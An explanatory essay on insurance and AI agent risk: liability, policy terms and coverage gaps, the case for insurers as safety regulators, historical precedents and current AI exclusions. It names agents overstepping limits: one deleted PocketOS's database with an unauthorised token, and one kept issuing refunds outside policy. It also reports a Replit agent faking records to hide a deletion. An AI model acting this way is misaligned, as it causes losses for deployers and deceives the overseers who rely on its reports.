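# Can insurance requirements make AI agents safer?

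## AI agents, the losses they cause and how insurance works

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little or no human direction at each step. Unlike a chatbot that only writes replies, an agent can send a payment or change a program itself. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle money. Agents have already wiped databases and paid refunds that company policy forbade.

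Firms usually insure against such losses. Some researchers, and many people who sell insurance, think insurers could also help prevent them. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to charge less to a company that makes a human approve large payments, runs the agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or logs everything the agent does. It can also turn away a company that does none of this. Measures like these, which make harm by an agent less likely or less severe, are called safeguards. Whether insurers can spread them depends on who runs agents, how agents lose money and what an insurance contract promises.

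### The companies behind an agent

An online retailer might use an AI agent to issue refunds and pay suppliers' invoices. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the retailer's refund rules and sends the money back.

Three companies are involved in building and running that agent. The model provider supplies the underlying AI model, usually a large language model like those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train. The developer builds the agent on that model by writing the standing instructions and connecting the model to the order records and the payment system, then sells the product. The deployer, here the retailer, uses the agent and decides how large a refund it may issue on its own and which bank accounts it can access. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both developer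 and deployer.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that all three need insurance. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents and so stands to gain from this conclusion, though the co-authors also include people from universities, large insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

When an agent loses money, the deployer may blame the developer for a faulty system, and the developer may reply that the deployer set the agent up badly or gave it too much access. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects such disputes to become common. The deployer often can't recover the loss from the model provider either. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that providers often disclaim consequential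 damages, meaning the losses that follow from a failure, such as a week of missed sales. The retailer can therefore expect to bear much of the loss unless an insurer covers it.

### What agents have broken so far

One of the best-documented losses happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was therefore the model provider, Cursor's maker the developer and PocketOS the deployer. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in PC Gamer, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when a credential failed to match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an unrelated access token (a password for software) that gave control over everything PocketOS kept with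 its hosting company, Railway. A single command then deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

The disruption lasted about 30 hours and effectively stopped business at some of the rental firms, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Crane and Railway have since said that the data is back, Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

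Accidents like the one at PocketOS have happened elsewhere. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database although its user had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to Trout and colleagues, it then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. In October 2026 an agent reportedly erased the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, so it has an incentive to count generously, but even a much shorter list would show that these accidents recur.

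The case closest to that of the retailer's agent comes from a 2026 CNBC report, which Todd retells in *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking*. A customer-service agent approved a refund outside company policy, and the customer left a positive review. Because the company had built it to earn positive reviews, the agent kept approving such refunds for weeks before anyone noticed.

False statements can be expensive too. In 2025 Cursor's support chatbot told users about a ban on simultaneous logins that the company had never introduced, and customers cancelled their accounts, according to Help Scout, a maker of customer-service software. Rosanes reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, is suing Google in a US court for at least $110 million, alleging that Google's AI Overviews published false claims about its business practices. The figure is Wolf River's own, and the case is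 only a rough guide to the losses an agent could cause, because AI Overviews summarises search results and takes no actions.

Some suits concern harm to the people using AI. Trout and colleagues compare the wrongful-death suits of 2025 with a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022, and take the difference as a sign that the worst incidents are getting worse. The best-known of those suits are about conversations with chatbots, so they are weaker evidence about agents than about AI products generally. In 2026, agents from several laboratories entered outside companies' systems during tests, with no reported damage, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted in Claims Journal.

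### The insurance contract

Suppose the retailer wants someone else to carry part of this risk. It pays an insurer a premium, the price of the policy, say $18,000 for a year. In return the insurer promises to pay for certain losses, up to a limit of $1 million. The retailer bears the first $50,000 of any loss itself, which is the deductible. It also agrees to coinsurance of 10%, a fixed share that it keeps of whatever loss remains. (These numbers are invented, as are the ones below.)

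Xu and colleagues put the same terms into a formula. Leaving out a factor for how firmly the evidence ties the loss to the agent, the insurer's payment on a loss *S* is

payment = (1 − ρ) × min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)

where *D* is the deductible, *C* the limit and ρ the coinsurance share. In words: subtract the deductible, cap what is left at the limit, then take off the retailer's share. For three sizes of loss this gives:

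| Loss | Insurer pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| $400,000 | $315,000 | $85,000 |
| $2,000,000 | $900,000 | $1,100,000 |

In the middle row, $350,000 remains after the deductible, and the retailer bears a tenth of that. In the bottom row, the cap reduces $1.95 million to $1 million before the insurer subtracts the coinsurance, so the retailer never receives more than $900,000. If the contract applied the coinsurance first, the insurer would pay the full $1 million.

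The premium has to cover what the insurer expects to pay. If the insurer estimates the chance of the $400,000 loss at 2% a year and the chance of the $2 million loss at 0.5%, its expected payment is 0.02 × $315,000 + 0.005 × $900,000, or $10,800 a year. The other $7,200 of the premium covers staff, brokers, profit and a reserve for bad years. Over many such policies, the insurer would pay out 60 cents in claims for every dollar of premium, a loss ratio of 60%.

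Deductibles and coinsurance make the policy cheaper and leave the retailer with money at stake. That matters because people insured against a loss may take less care to avoid it, which economists call moral hazard.

The insurer estimates those probabilities as part of underwriting, which means deciding whom to cover, on what terms and at what price. An underwriter looking at the retailer would want to know how many payments the agent makes, how large they can get, who approves the large ones and whether anyone reads the logs. She might then add a coverage condition, which is something the retailer must do or have in place for the insurer to issue the policy or to pay. For instance, she might require a human to approve every payment above $5,000. She might also add an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the cover, such as losses from cryptocurrency payments.

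A policy's headline limit can also mislead a buyer. In *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, Salangsang (2026) warns of sublimits, which are lower caps on particular kinds of loss. In Salangsang's example, a company with $5 million of cyber cover might collect only $500,000 on an AI claim.

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. An insurer that covers a thousand retailers could face more claims in one year than it has the capital to pay, so it pays a reinsurer to take on part of its losses, which might be everything above $20 million a year. Reinsurance lets a small insurer sell policies with high limits. It also gives the reinsurer influence over what the insurer covers, because an insurer that loses its reinsurance for a risk may have to stop covering that risk.

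### Which policy an agent loss falls under

Businesses can buy two broad kinds of insurance. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the retailer's overpaid refunds, the cost of rebuilding its order database and the sales it misses while the site is down. Liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to others and the cost of defending the claim. One incident can lead to both kinds of loss. PocketOS lost its own data and 30 hours of operation, and the rental firms that could not trade might have claimed against it.

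A deployer can owe money because of what its agent says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, explains such results through apparent authority, the rule that a business is bound when its own conduct leads a reasonable customer to rely on someone or something that speaks for it. A chatbot with the company's branding and an official customer-service role fits this rule easily. If a retailer's agent promises a refund, the retailer may have to honour it.

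Few companies have a policy written for agents, so they usually claim first under one of three older products. Cyber insurance combines first-party and liability cover, including ransom payments, business interruption, system recovery, forensic investigation and legal costs. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, pays when a mistake in the policyholder's services harms a client or customer. Amrish Singh, whose company Liberate supplies AI agents to insurers, would put a mistaken rebooking email written by an airline's AI in this category (Hinton, 2026, *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?*). General liability insurance covers injury to people, damage to property and certain harms from publication, including defamation, so it is the likely starting point for a wrongful-death suit or a complaint like Wolf River's.

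Most of these policies never mention AI. If such a policy pays for an AI loss anyway, insurers call it silent cover, while affirmative cover explicitly includes AI losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was silent. The estimate deserves some caution because AIUC sells affirmative cover and insurers do not measure silent exposure. If the figure is even roughly right, though, most insurers now carrying agent risk have not set a price for it, and an insurer that never asked about the agent cannot offer a discount for safeguards. This is changing as insurers exclude AI from some policies and explicitly cover it in others.

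Cyber insurance is poorly suited to losses such as an agent deleting a database, because insurers wrote these policies with break-ins in mind. According to the Reuters story in Claims Journal, most are designed around a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data through unauthorised access or an attack that takes down a server. An agent can cause the same loss while using access that its owner deliberately gave it. In the story's example, a company lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. There is no hacker, and there may have been no unauthorised access at the outset.

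Salangsang applies the point to PocketOS. The agent used a valid credential and no attacker was involved, so a cyber insurer might not have to pay. But PocketOS had never given the agent that token for the job, so a lawyer could argue that using it was unauthorised. A court would then have to decide whether a company's own software can be an intruder. Existing policies also address events other than attacks. Xu and colleagues list outages among them, and PocketOS had an outage.

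Insurers disagree less about cases where an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. QBE, a large insurer, told Reuters that its cyber policy covers the resulting losses. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla AI sells AI insurance, agreed that cyber policies will cover some agent losses, but said "the harder cases are where there is no conventional attacker". Some insurers may decide that a costly choice by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event.

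The refund agent that sought good reviews is one such case. It didn't break into any system, and no system went down. The customers who received the money hadn't stolen it, and they had no complaint to bring, so neither professional nor general liability cover would pay. If the agent did this for six weeks, the retailer could hold all three policies and still bear the whole loss.

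## The argument that insurers can act as safety regulators

Suppose an insurer agrees to cover the retailer's refund agent on the condition that a human approves every payment above $5,000. That condition reduces harm only if six premises are true.

1. Someone is liable for the harm. If an agent harms a stranger and no law makes anyone pay, no firm needs cover for that harm and no insurer has a reason to prevent it.
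2. The liable party has insurance. Insurers have no hold over a firm that never applies for a policy.
3. The insurer can observe the firm's safeguards. Otherwise careful and careless firms look alike and pay the same.
4. The price or the terms depend on those safeguards. An insurer that knows about the approval step but charges the same without it gives the retailer no reason to pay for it.
5. The firm responds by changing how the agent works, and not only its paperwork. An employee who approves 300 payments an hour without reading them satisfies the condition and prevents nothing.
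6. The gain in safety exceeds the moral hazard. If the retailer feels protected and triples the agent's spending limit, total losses could rise even though the approval step works.

The argument can fail for most agents even if each premise holds for most of them. If each of the first five premises held for 80% of agents, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about 33%. The premises probably aren't independent, though, since insurers can more easily price coverage for a firm whose safeguards are easy to observe.

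Insurers can affect safety in other ways too. One that knows nothing about a firm's safeguards can still charge more for a larger deployment. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even crude pricing of this kind would discourage AI companies from taking on too much risky activity. (Trout finished the underlying research before joining AIUC.)

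### Why an insurer might do a regulator's job

The best-known defence of using insurers as safety regulators is *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue. They argue that insurers often know more about risk than governments do and have more reason to judge it accurately. An agency that sets a bad safety standard doesn't pay for the resulting accidents, but an insurer that misjudges a risk does. Insurers also see thousands of claims, while a court sees one accident at a time and only the evidence the two sides present.

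An insurer also has reasons to want fewer accidents, as Ben-Shahar and Logue explain in a condensed version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Once the retailer has paid its premium, the insurer keeps the money it would have paid out for each covered loss that doesn't happen. An insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent losses can also undercut its rivals.

An insurer's main tool is a premium that varies with the customer's precautions. Suppose the human approval step would cost the retailer $4,000 a year in staff time and reduce the insurer's expected payments by $6,000. The insurer can offer a $5,000 discount, leaving both $1,000 better off. For a smaller shop with the same staff costs, the step might save only $1,000 in claims, so the insurer would offer at most $1,000 and the shop would sensibly decline. A law requiring human approval would force both businesses to adopt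 it. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare such premiums to a tax on risk, which leaves each firm to decide which precautions are worth paying for.

Insurers can also reward precautions that mostly help other people. LoJack, a transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, deters car theft in general, so much of the benefit goes to people who never bought one. Few owners would pay to protect other people's cars, but an insurer that covers many cars gains from the general fall in theft. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurance discounts for LoJack were often 20%.

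Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers reduce risk in this way much less often than enthusiasts think. In their view, most of what insurers do only partly offsets the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. A deductible, for example, makes the retailer more careful than it would be with full insurance, but less careful than it would be with no insurance at all.

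Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that competition helps as much as Ben-Shahar and Logue suggest. If one insurer spends money teaching a client to run agents safely, a rival that spent nothing can offer that client a lower price and take its business (their argument is summarised in Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Under competition, insurers therefore benefit from demanding safeguards that reduce claims within the policy year, but have little reason to invest in improvements that take longer.

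Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers as a group profit from risk and so have an incentive to keep it high. However, car insurers lobbied to make airbags compulsory, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of that claim. For AI agents, a more serious obstacle seems to be that clients can leave for a cheaper rival. Most policies last a year, so an insurer that invests in a good safeguard could lose the client while the safeguard is still useful.

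### When insurance reduces harm overall

Both sides can point to real cases, so Trout asks when each is right. Trout's test is the "net regulatory effect", which is the harm that insurers' safety efforts prevent minus the harm that moral hazard adds.

Suppose a company causes $100,000 of expected harm a year without insurance. After buying a policy, it becomes less careful, which adds $15,000 of expected harm. If the insurer's conditions then remove $30,000, the net regulatory effect is $15,000 and expected harm falls to $85,000. If they remove only $10,000, the effect is −$5,000 and expected harm rises to $105,000. The insurer could then truthfully say that its conditions prevented losses, even though the company would have been safer without the policy. Abraham and Schwarcz think most insurance looks like the second case.

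Trout replies that the effect of insurance depends on how careful the company was before it bought the policy. If the company already took every precaution worth its cost, an insurer can at best cancel out the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurance can help on balance only if something had already distorted the company's incentives. For example, a company might be too poor to pay for the damage it could do, or it might skip safety research because rivals would copy the results for free. Managers also tend to neglect rare disasters that probably won't happen while they are in the job.

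Insurers may be better placed to think about rare disasters because regulators require them to plan for such events, which few software companies do. EU rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving a year's foreseeable losses, which means failing no more than about once in 200 years.

Even where the incentives need correcting, insurers may not work to prevent losses. Trout finds that specialised insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) have the best record of preventing losses, and Abraham and Schwarcz agree that specialists can do it well. People in the industry also told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million.

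A liability insurer can also save money by helping a client avoid blame for an accident instead of helping to prevent it. Trout considers this the worst way regulation by insurance can fail, and cites work by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff on cyber insurers whose lawyers withheld investigation findings from clients.

Trout developed this framework with the largest model providers in mind, and it gives less reason to expect that insurers will make ordinary deployers safer. The retailer wants a $1 million limit, probably from a general insurer that sells thousands of similar policies. An engineer's visit could cost the insurer more than it expects to save on claims, so it is more likely to send the retailer a questionnaire.

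### Harm to customers and harm to bystanders

Trout expects insurance to reduce harm to bystanders more than harm to customers, because customers can punish a careless company themselves. If the retailer's agent keeps charging customers twice, they will shop elsewhere and leave bad reviews, so the retailer would have to fix the agent even if nobody could sue. Under that pressure, neither an insurer's discount nor moral hazard would do much to change how careful the retailer is.

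A bystander harmed by a retailer's AI agent can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Suppose the agent checks a competitor's prices so often that the competitor's website crashes. The retailer loses no sales by ignoring the complaint, so the threat of liability is its main reason to be careful. If the retailer underestimates that threat or couldn't pay the damages, pressure from customers won't make up for it, which leaves more carelessness for an insurer to correct.

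The contrast weakens when customers can't judge what they are buying. In the economic research that Trout reviews, companies take less care the harder it is for buyers to see how safe a product is. The safety of agents seems hard to judge. PocketOS could hardly have told from a product demonstration that Cursor's agent would pick up an unrelated token and use it to delete a database. Buyers might learn something from the certificate of an insurer that has to pay for failures that they wouldn't learn from a developer's own assurances. This exception favours AIUC, but that doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound.

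Many of the recorded losses from AI agents fell on the deployer itself. The first premise holds in these cases even if nobody is liable, because the company that made the mistake already pays for it and so already wants to avoid the loss. An insurer could still help a deployer that underestimates the danger or doesn't know which safeguards work. But if the deployer understands the danger, insurance mainly removes some of its reason to be careful.

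Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. According to Trout, some studies find that insurance against small, frequent pollution worsened companies' environmental records, and others find at best a weak improvement. For rarer and larger accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, insurance appears to have reduced the harm. If agents are similar, insurers will do least to reduce the bad refunds and other small errors that deployers see most often.

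### How much of the historical gain insurers caused

Advocates often point to industries that became safer while insurers were involved. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways in which liability insurers regulate, including pricing, research, advice on preventing losses and dealings with public regulators. If insurers' research made an industry safer, that is little evidence that premium discounts change what a company does.

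Underwriters Laboratories succeeded mainly in research and testing. Insurers founded it in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, as Trout and colleagues recount. It studied the risks, wrote standards and certified products that met them. Trout, Dattani and Kvist present it as a model for AI in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, but they don't estimate how many fires it prevented. (Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC.) Cities adopted wiring rules and manufacturers improved their products over the same period, so even a good count of electrical fires wouldn't isolate the laboratory's effect. The case does show that competing insurers can fund a shared testing body when a new technology threatens them all.

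US traffic deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the 20th century, and Trout, Dattani and Kvist say the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety contributed through its crash ratings and its lobbying for airbags. But insurers founded the institute in 1959, so it can't explain any of the fall in the century's first six decades. After that, seat belts, better roads, drink-driving laws, emergency medicine and federal safety standards also saved lives. The ratings also work largely through car buyers, who choose safer models and so push manufacturers to improve them. Trout expects this kind of customer pressure to work without much help from insurance.

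Car insurers that monitor individual drivers provide a more direct test. Jin and Vasserman studied US drivers who let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. Trout reports that the drivers who signed up were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still once monitored. This supports the premises about observation, price and response together. But Trout also cites a study of traffic deaths by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. The two results are compatible, because monitoring can make the drivers who accept it more careful even if insurance can make drivers careless. However, the insurer needs reliable information about what the driver does, which an annual questionnaire doesn't provide.

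Anaesthesia safety improved as much as road safety did, and in far less time. A commonly quoted estimate is that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 anaesthetics to about 1 in 100,000, though the figures depend on which deaths researchers attribute to the anaesthetic. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists looked for patterns in insurers' files on closed malpractice cases. Trout and colleagues say the resulting practices "helped drive" the fall in deaths.

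That wording is fair, because during the same years hospitals adopted pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and warn when a patient's oxygen is falling, and training and drugs improved. The claim files strengthened the case for better monitoring, so the project and the new equipment aren't entirely separate causes. But the insurers mainly contributed information, while doctors did the analysis and their professional society promoted the results. A similar project for AI agents would need insurers to share their claim files, and it could work even if no insurer offered a discount for a safeguard.

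Workers' compensation is the example that best fits the full argument. In the 1910s, US states began making employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and most employers bought insurance to cover the cost. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout says improvements in technology and safety practices then halved injury rates between 1926 and 1945.

It is hard to credit insurers with the whole fall, because it began more than a decade after the first laws and spanned the Depression and the Second World War, which changed who was working and what they did. Machinery also improved. Employers had a reason apart from insurance to make work safer, since workers ask for higher pay to do dangerous jobs, according to a FindLaw reference article on workplace safety.

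Better evidence comes from workers' compensation insurance, where an employer's premium rises with its own past claims. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that this practice, called experience rating, made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. A small firm has so few accidents that one good year could easily be luck, so its insurer can't adjust the premium much.

Harrington and Danzon, in *Rate Regulation, Safety Incentives, and Loss Growth in Workers' Compensation Insurance*, studied what happened when regulators held premiums down. If premiums encourage safety, holding them down should lead to more injuries. They found that insurers' losses grew faster after tighter price controls, and concluded that injuries had probably become more frequent or more severe. Losses are an imperfect measure of injuries, since they also rise when treatment costs more or workers claim more readily.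 Still, the study tests whether price affects safety, which the other precedents mostly don't.

The incentive also has to be large enough. A 1991 Cato Institute article examines the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that has inspected American workplaces since the 1970s. Meeting OSHA's first standards would have cost the average firm at least $300 per worker. Inspections were so rare and fines so low that ignoring the standards cost an expected $17 per worker, and many firms ignored them. According to the article, studies of that decade found no effect on safety. Cato is generally hostile to regulation, but the same arithmetic applies to insurers, because a firm won't buy a $300 safeguard to get a $17 discount.

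### Insurance depends on liability

Workers' compensation insurers had a reason to send inspectors because the law had already made employers pay for workers' injuries. In 2025 the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, written for California's government, suggested that encouraging insurance could by itself make AI companies take account of the harm they do to others. Weil and Arnold (2025) replied in comments on the draft that insurance is unlikely to do this without liability. A company that doesn't expect to pay for a harm has no reason to insure against it.

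Making insurance compulsory doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the retailer's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $400,000 of harm to strangers, an expected harm of $8,000. A $3,000 safeguard would halve the expected harm, for a net benefit to society of $1,000. If the retailer has to pay for all the harm, the insurer saves $4,000 in expected claims and can offer a discount that covers the cost of the safeguard.

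Now suppose that the law lets victims recover only a quarter of their losses. The safeguard then saves the insurer $1,000, so the insurer can't offer a larger discount without losing money, and the retailer won't spend $3,000 on the safeguard to get that discount. Requiring the retailer to hold a policy doesn't change these figures. Weil and Arnold write that insurance would "cease to accurately track risk". They list several ways this could happen, including gaps in existing law, weak enforcement, federal laws that override state ones, and safe harbours, which protect companies from lawsuits if they follow certain rules.

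Victims in the United States have four main routes to compensation, according to Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, a report whose authors include staff of the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa:

- Negligence law makes people pay for foreseeable physical injuries that reasonable care would have prevented.
- Products liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products, whether or not they were careless.
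- The rule on abnormally dangerous activities does the same for unusual activities that remain very risky even with reasonable care.
- Employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents.

The first two routes fit agents imperfectly because, as Weil and colleagues describe them, both are about injuries, while most agent accidents so far have led to lost money or data. A business that loses money usually has to rely on its contract to recover it. PocketOS's customers had contracts with PocketOS, but a stranger whose website an agent crashes has no contract to rely on.

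Insurers' effect on safety also depends on which company is legally responsible for the loss. When a model provider's contract leaves the loss with the deployer, an insurer can press the deployer to limit the agent's access or keep separate backups, either of which might have saved PocketOS's database. But the insurer can't influence how the provider trains the model unless it insures the provider too. Trout sees a growing consensus among scholars that frontier model developers can reduce harm at the lowest cost. If so, current contracts lead insurers to put much of their pressure on deployers when developers could reduce harm for less.

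The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make manufacturers of AI systems easier to sue. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Trout thinks this kind of strict liability suits insurance well because it leaves lawyers less to argue about and makes preventing harm the better investment.

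But the directive protects only individuals, and only against death, injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for business, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. It gives developers' insurers a new reason to worry about an agent that deletes someone's family photographs, but a company that loses its customer database can't claim compensation under it.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped more of these victims by making fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have given claimants access to evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision (Riedenstein, 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*). A European business that loses money because of someone else's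 agent must therefore still rely on its contracts and on national law, which varies by country.

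## Discounts, conditions and exclusions in the policies now on sale

An insurer that wants a human to approve the retailer's large payments can write that requirement into the policy in several ways. Suppose a policy covering mistaken payments starts in January, when a human approves every payment above $5,000. In July the staff fall behind and the retailer switches the approval step off. In September the agent pays a forged invoice for $400,000. The insurer would owe $315,000 on the terms described earlier, but it may owe nothing, depending on how the underwriter wrote the requirement.

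### When a deployer drops a safeguard mid-year

If the approval step only earned the retailer a discount, the insurer will usually have to pay the claim. The retailer described its agent truthfully in January, and changing the agent in July doesn't make that description false. Unless the contract obliges the retailer to report such changes, the insurer can only charge more at renewal, after giving a full year's discount for six months of approvals.

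A condition for issuing the policy is hardly stronger. The underwriter would have refused to insure the retailer without the approval step, but the retailer had it on the day she decided. If the retailer lied about it, the insurer may be able to void the whole policy. Some countries have laws about later changes. Germany's Insurance Contract Act forbids policyholders to increase the insured risk without the insurer's consent, and a policyholder that does so deliberately can lose cover for the resulting losses.

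Elsewhere an insurer can make the approval step a duty for the whole policy period. The retailer would then have broken its contract in July, though that doesn't always free the insurer from paying. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, breaking this kind of promise suspends the cover until the policyholder fixes the breach, but the insurer can't rely on a breach that couldn't have made the actual loss more likely. The insurer could refuse the $400,000 claim, but it would probably have to pay if the agent had deleted the order database instead, since a person approving payments wouldn't have prevented that. Similarly, in New York a breach defeats a claim only if it materially increases the risk of loss.

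The insurer could also exclude losses that occur when an agent is run in a certain way, such as losses from any payment above $5,000 that no human approved. The retailer could then switch off the approval step without breaking a promise to the insurer. The loss from the forged invoice would not be covered, but the rest of the policy would continue, and cover for large payments would return as soon as the retailer switched the step back on. The insurer wouldn't have to inspect the agent during the year, but it generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so it would need records of who approved what.

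An insurer can refuse to cover firms without an approval step only before the contract starts or at renewal. If it learns in August that a firm has dropped the step, it might want to cancel early. Once a business policy has run for 60 days, New York allows this only for listed reasons, which include an act that substantially increases the hazard. Cancellation also applies only to the future, so an insurer that first learns of the change from a claim in September can't cancel to avoid paying that claim.

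These details matter more for agents than for most things that businesses insure. Factory owners rarely remove their sprinklers between renewals, but a deployer can change an agent's permissions in a minute. Trout and colleagues propose testing insured agents as often as every quarter and giving policyholders time to fix any problems found. Policyholders that didn't fix them would face a higher premium or lose their cover at renewal. But under the proposal, auditors would recheck the full set of controls only once a year, so an insurer could still miss a change made between audits.

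### The exclusions available since January 2026

Large American insurers have been preparing much blunter wording on AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms on which most US general liability policies are based. In January 2026 it gave insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI.

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the version for product liability, removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. It makes no exception for safeguards, so a company loses this cover even if a human approves every action. A second form removes cover for harms such as defamation, and a third, the broadest, removes both kinds of cover. The broker Gallagher, in *What construction companies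 should know*, warns that the broadest form may apply even when AI is only one cause of a loss.

Losing general liability cover has a narrower effect for agents than it may seem, because ISO's standard form doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. The loss would hurt a company facing a wrongful-death suit, but PocketOS would have struggled to claim for its database even with the cover.

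Exclusions in professional liability policies apply more directly to what agents do. The insurer W. R. Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors and omissions policies and for policies that protect directors and pension fund managers, according to Insurance Journal (2026). *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a lawyer's presentation to the Lloyd's insurance market in London, gives the full text of such a clause. The clause excludes claims over any "actual or alleged" use of AI by anyone. It specifically covers promises made by a chatbot, so an airline with this clause would be uninsured for a case like *Moffatt*. The clause also lists inadequate AI procedures and training, but a company can't regain cover by improving them.

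Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain such clauses. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026.

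But insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hold back for fear of losing customers. No leading court case had yet tested the wording. According to CSIS, ISO was by then already drafting further exclusions, this time for agentic AI.

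### Insurers that name AI and keep covering it

Other insurers have responded to silent cover by stating what they will cover. Rosanes reports in *Insurers rethink policy wording as AI risks rise* that CFC, a specialist insurer, has added explicit AI cover to seven of its products, including professional liability and technology errors and omissions. In Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* (2026), Bryan Boyle of the insurer MSIG USA says the industry will probably begin by sorting out which policy covers which AI loss, much as it did with cyber risk.

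In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that QBE and Beazley were adding sublimits for some AI losses. QBE's sublimit applies to "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's AI system and use it without paying. Life Insurance International, summarising the report, described the changes as new restrictions on payouts. Assured (2026), a cyber insurance broker, replied that most cyber policies had never mentioned LLMjacking, so a stated cap gives customers more certainty about their cover. QBE told Assured that its core cyber cover was unchanged.

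Whether a new sublimit leaves the customer better or worse off depends on what the old wording would have paid. Suppose the customer has a $400,000 loss and the new sublimit is $100,000. If a court would certainly have awarded the full amount under the old policy, the customer has lost $300,000 of cover. If the customer had less than a one in four chance of winning, the guaranteed $100,000 is worth more than the old cover, even before counting legal fees.

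Neither reading has much to do with safeguards, because the reports don't tie these sublimits to how a company runs its AI. The pressure to adopt safeguards comes from underwriters' questions. According to CSIS, Beazley requires answers about AI governance as a condition of cover. Risk & Insurance reports that underwriters at renewal look for audit trails and for a person who can override the model. Hopkins suggests that application forms first ask who will check the AI's output and what qualifies them, a question an underwriter could put to the retailer almost word for word.

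### Policies written for AI

A handful of insurers and start-ups sell policies designed for AI losses. Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. The highest reported limit is $50 million per customer. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need roughly 10 to 100 times that much, but $50 million is more than enough for the retailer, which wants $1 million.

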